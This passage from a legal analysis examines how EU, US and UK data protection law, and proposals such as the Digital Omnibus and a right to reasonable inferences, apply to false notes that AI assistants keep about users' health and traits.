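| Can the user see them? | Yes, with limits such as trade secrets | Yes in California, except for trade secrets; no general federal right | Yes, after a reasonable and proportionate search |
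| Can she correct them? | Yes for false facts; disputed for judgements | In California, unless the company finds them more likely than not accurate | Yes for false facts; a clearly labelled opinion may stand |
| Can she delete them? | Yes, on listed grounds | Varies; California's 2026 regulations cover only data collected from her, but a new law strengthens deletion | Yes, on listed grounds |
| Who can enforce or sue? | Data protection authorities; users can sue | Mostly state regulators and attorneys general; users can sue under a few laws, such as Washington's | The ICO; users can sue |

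## Proposals to change the law

Several scholars want the law to give people more control over what companies conclude about them. The European Commission wants to simplify the GDPR, partly to make AI development easier, and the member states' governments agreed on their own version of its plan in October 2026. Neither set of proposals neatly fits an assistant's note such as "User has heart failure", because the scholars were thinking mostly of scores and profiles, and the Commission mostly of training data.

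### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who think the GDPR protects inferences too weakly, propose a right limited to "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and a company uses it for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The note about Ana would qualify because it concerns her health, even though nobody uses it to make a significant decision, but a note that she likes Nirvana would not.

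Before drawing such inferences, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and acceptable for it;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The maker of an assistant can't justify Ana's note in advance, because it doesn't know what she will type. It could only justify a general practice, such as inferring users' health conditions from everyday requests to personalise advice. It would then have to defend treating a request for recipes as evidence of illness. It could fairly say that a heart condition is relevant to advice about walks, though hardly to advice about films.

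The reliability requirement would do the most to reduce the attributes that AI assistants invent about users. To meet it, a company would need to know how often its assistant's notes about users' health are false, and how often they attribute a relative's illness to the user. The scores OpenAI has published for ChatGPT's memory don't measure either rate.

Even a reliable method makes mistakes. If 97 of every 100 health notes were true, the company might well justify its practice, yet the note about Ana could be one of the three false ones. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore add a right to challenge an unreasonable inference after it is made. This would do little for Ana, who can already have a false fact corrected, but more for the user whose ChatGPT memory recorded a fear of failure. He could argue that a few messages about his career were a poor basis for a psychological judgement, without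 having to prove what he feels.

Wachter and Mittelstadt compare their proposal to the "right to be forgotten" and call it a "right on how to be seen". They think researchers who work on explaining algorithms have neglected the question of what a company may conclude. If an assistant told a user that it recommended easy books because it had judged him to be slow, he would have a clear explanation but still no ground for complaint.

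Germany's Federal Data Protection Act already has a narrow rule of this kind for credit scores. The data must be demonstrably relevant to the probability the agency calculates, and the method must be scientifically recognised. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts about whether the GDPR allows this national rule. If it doesn't, the EU would have to legislate for such a test.

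### Cost, secrecy and free expression

A general assistant may draw thousands of kinds of conclusions, and documenting a justification for each would be expensive. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences resolves much of this objection, since Article 9 already has a fairly short list of sensitive subjects. A company can also test a sample of its assistant's notes, as Dash and colleagues did, though their method only measures whether a conversation supports a note. The company would have to ask users to learn whether the notes are true, which costs more and raises further privacy problems.

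Companies would also object that they were giving away trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that their right would have to be balanced against intellectual property, trade secrets and the freedom to conduct a business, and they think EU law already protects models and inferences extensively. But an error rate reveals very little about how a model works. If a company claimed that its error rate was secret, a regulator or court could examine the material and weigh the competing interests, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

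Freedom of expression matters most for journalists, critics and historians, whose work often involves drawing unflattering conclusions about people. The GDPR already requires member states to accommodate that work. A note that an assistant keeps for its own use contributes nothing to public debate, so the free-expression objection to regulating it is weak. The objection would be stronger in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and disseminating information is speech.

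The most troubling objection is a practical one from Häuselmann and Custers, that every company would simply declare its inferences reliable. To prevent this, the advance justification would have to include figures and a description of the test, so that a regulator could repeat it. Häuselmann and Custers propose instead that a company should have to justify an inference when someone contests it, which avoids relying on a declaration made in advance. But Ana would have to find the assistant's note about her before she could contest it, whereas a duty to test would apply before the assistant had written anything about her.

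### Changing how memories work

Some modest changes to an assistant's design would help Ana more than a new right. Regulators could arguably already require these changes under Article 25, which obliges companies to build data protection into their systems.

The company could show the source of each memory. If "User has heart failure" appeared beside the message in which Ana wrote that her father has heart failure, she would see the mistake within seconds. Silva Gomes recommends that companies keep traceable records of inferences, which would make this possible. A single line in a background profile may rest on dozens of chats, so the company might show only the most important ones. It should record the source chats when it writes the line, because if it asked the model afterwards where a claim came from, the model could invent the answer too.

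Labelling guesses, as the UK regulator's guidance recommends, works only if the system can distinguish them from what the user said. Ana's assistant presumably treated its guess about her illness as something she had said. A separate check could compare each note with the conversation and mark the poorly supported ones, which made up about 9% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' study. The label should also change what the assistant does. With "possibly has heart failure" in Ana's file, it could ask "Do you need an easy route?" before leaving out the hills, and her answer would expose the error.

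The assistant could instead ask before saving a note. Asking about every note would be tiresome, since ChatGPT wrote about one for every eleven messages. Asking only about sensitive notes would be little burden, since Dash and colleagues' figures imply roughly two questions per user over at least 90 days. The question "Shall I remember that you have heart failure?" would have stopped Ana's note immediately. If the company also explained properly what it would do with the information, a "yes" could serve as the explicit consent that Article 9 requires. The weakness is that the system that made the mistake also has to ask the question, and it won't ask about a note it doesn't recognise as sensitive.

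### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as a way to reduce costs for businesses and make the EU more competitive, and said it would preserve existing standards of protection. Industry groups agreed with the aim. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, technology associations complain of overlapping and often contradictory rules that create unnecessary costs. The changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), but the changes to the GDPR are still a proposal.

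The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate legislation, spent the first half of 2026 cutting back the GDPR part of the proposal. Denmark complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that "there is not much simplification left". According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft position was ready on 22 June but came off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time.

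Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and the governments agreed on a position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany objected mainly that the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

The table compares the two versions. It uses the more detailed June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), for access requests and automated decisions.

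| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Information is not personal data for a company that cannot identify the person | The definition stays; a new Article 25a covers pseudonymised data |
| AI | New Article 88c on legitimate interests, with an unconditional right to object | New Article 88bis on legitimate interests, with the right to object in Article 21 |
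| Special category data | New exception for leftover sensitive data in AI systems and models | A narrower exception, for incidental leftovers |
| Access requests | Companies may refuse requests that serve other purposes than data protection, and very broad ones | June draft: the company must demonstrate an abusive intention |
| Automated decisions | Article 22 becomes a list of permitted decisions | June draft: Article 22 remains a right, with a clarification about contracts |

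#### Who holds personal data

The Commission wanted to write a version of *EDPS v SRB* into the definition of personal data. Under this change, information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person, even if the company might later pass it to someone who could. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

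The governments had begun to drop the change that same month. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed its removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments' October text instead adds an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code or something similar replaces the person's name. According to KIberblick, such data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but they become personal again if the recipient passes them to someone who can. A company that processes data on another's behalf always remains subject to the GDPR. Rudl thinks the governments only appear to have left the definition of personal data unchanged.

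Neither version changes anything for the company that runs Ana's assistant, since it knows whose account the note is in. Neither requires information to be true to count as personal data. The change matters if Ana uses an assistant in a supermarket's app and the model's developer knows her only as a random number. The developer could have argued under the Commission's text that it held no personal data about her. The Council's text rules out that argument if the developer works on the supermarket's behalf, which settles the question about processors that *EDPS v SRB* left open.

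#### Legitimate interests in AI

Companies already rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, but regulators and campaigners have disputed how far they may do so. The Commission's Article 88c would have expressly recognised this basis. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the article's safeguards, including a balancing test, transparency and an unconditional right to object. The two data protection authorities supported the article provided that the law added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026), but the governments rejected it in April. It returned under the Irish presidency as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions, urged governments to reject it.

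Two days after the vote, noyb published *AI*, a statement in which Max Schrems calls the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb reads Article 88bis as making any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including old chats and data about people who never used the product. It also argues that the article's references to the right to object and to technical safeguards add nothing, because those rules would apply anyway.

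KIberblick argues instead that a company must still weigh its interests against the user's, because that test is part of legitimate interests as a legal basis. This seems the better interpretation of the law. But noyb's concern is valid in practice, because a regulator will find it harder to rule that a company's interest isn't legitimate once the statute names AI as an example.

The article covers the operation of AI systems as well as their training, so it would apply to the memories an assistant keeps about users. A company would have a stronger case for relying on legitimate interests to keep notes on Ana's taste in music without asking her. The article would not help it keep the note "User has heart failure", because legitimate interests don't lift the ban on processing health data. The duty of accuracy applies whatever the legal basis.

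For users, the two versions differ most on the right to object. The Commission's unconditional right would have let Ana stop the processing without giving a reason. The Council's text refers instead to Article 21, under which she needs reasons connected with her situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. However, KIberblick reports that the Council's text applies the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Today a company can defeat an objection by relying on its contract with the user. If the courts accepted KIberblick's reading, Ana could object to the note even if the company relied on its contract with her, and noyb would be wrong that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing. But a court might still hold that the reference brings in Article 21 with all its existing limits.

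#### Leftover health data

Very large training datasets contain sensitive information that developers did not want. The Commission therefore proposed an exception to Article 9 for this data. According to KIberblick, the Council's version would require a company to delete any sensitive data it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the system's output and away from third parties.

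Under the Commission's text, the maker of an assistant might have argued that an unwanted health note was left over from operating the system. The Council of the EU's June draft rules out that argument, because the exception does not cover sensitive data that people provide to an AI system while using it, or data that the company needs for its purpose. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier version with the same limit on data from prompts. Ana's message about her father was a prompt, and the assistant keeps the note to use it, so the company would still need explicit consent under the June draft.

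A draft leaked shortly before the Commission's announcement included a change that would have affected inferences much more. It would have limited most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. "User has heart failure" might still have been covered, but low-salt recipes and an interest in blood-pressure monitors would not have been. The change would have undone much of *OT* and *Lindenapotheke*. The Commission left it out of its final proposal.

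#### Asking for the profile

The proposed limits on access requests could harm Ana the most, because she has to find a note before she can correct it. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's own data. It also wanted to reduce the proof companies need to show that a request is excessive, and to treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive.

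That last idea would make it harder for users to find out what an assistant has inferred about them. Ana doesn't know what the assistant has concluded about her, so she would naturally ask for everything. A company could call this too broad and tell her to be more specific, which she can't be until she has seen the profile. The limit on purposes could also stop her from requesting the profile for a dispute with an insurer, although the Court of Justice allowed a patient to request his dental records for a similar reason. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

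Under the Council's June draft, the company must show that the user's intention was abusive. Examples include provoking a refusal to demand compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The Court had already decided something close to this in *Brillen Rottler*. Under the draft, repeated requests "are not automatically excessive", which would help a user whose background profile changes every few weeks. A less reassuring example is that of people who use a right to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a company could try to apply to a user who was gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

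#### Automated decisions

The Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them. It also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The June draft restores the right but seems to keep the clarification about contracts. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's main safeguards against harmful automated decisions and welcomes the Council's retreat from the Commission's proposal.

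The clarification would make it easier for a company to defend an automatic restriction on an adult its system mistook for a minor. It wouldn't help an insurer that rejected Ana because of her supposed illness, since contractual necessity alone is not enough for decisions based on health data. No version of the article would cover her walks.

#### Two smaller changes

The June draft would extend the duty to build in data protection to processors. If a supermarket's assistant ran on another company's model, that company would have its own duty to design the memory with accuracy in mind. The draft would also replace the national lists of the kinds of processing that require an impact assessment with a single EU list. If that list included background profiles, every maker of an assistant that compiles them would have to carry out an assessment.

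Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position, as described in published accounts, would change the duty of accuracy or the right to rectification. A false note would therefore remain personal data, and Ana could still have it corrected. The changes would mainly affect her when she asks for the profile, objects to a note, or tries to find out which company holds it. Under the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the Commission's proposal, a company weighing its interests against the user's should consider, among other things, whether the processing aims at "accurate and safe outputs", which would count in the company's favour. A company could use that to justify collecting more data about its users, but users would gain no new way to make it check what it has already written.

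### Where the negotiations stand

As of early December 2026, the European Parliament has no agreed position. In October, Stroebele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described its camps as still far apart. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks there paused after a split within the centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

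Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can start negotiating a common text with the Council and the Commission only after that, so the EU will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that national leaders set in March.

Campaigners can't count on Parliament to protect personal data more strictly than the Council. Before the Irish presidency began, Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, said that the Council was defending the GDPR's core protections and that Parliament might be more willing to reduce them. The governments' later agreement on Article 88bis reduces that contrast. If Parliament restored the Commission's wording on broad access requests, users would find it harder to obtain their profiles. This would matter for ChatGPT users because OpenAI is replacing their list of saved memories with a profile that it shows them only in summary.
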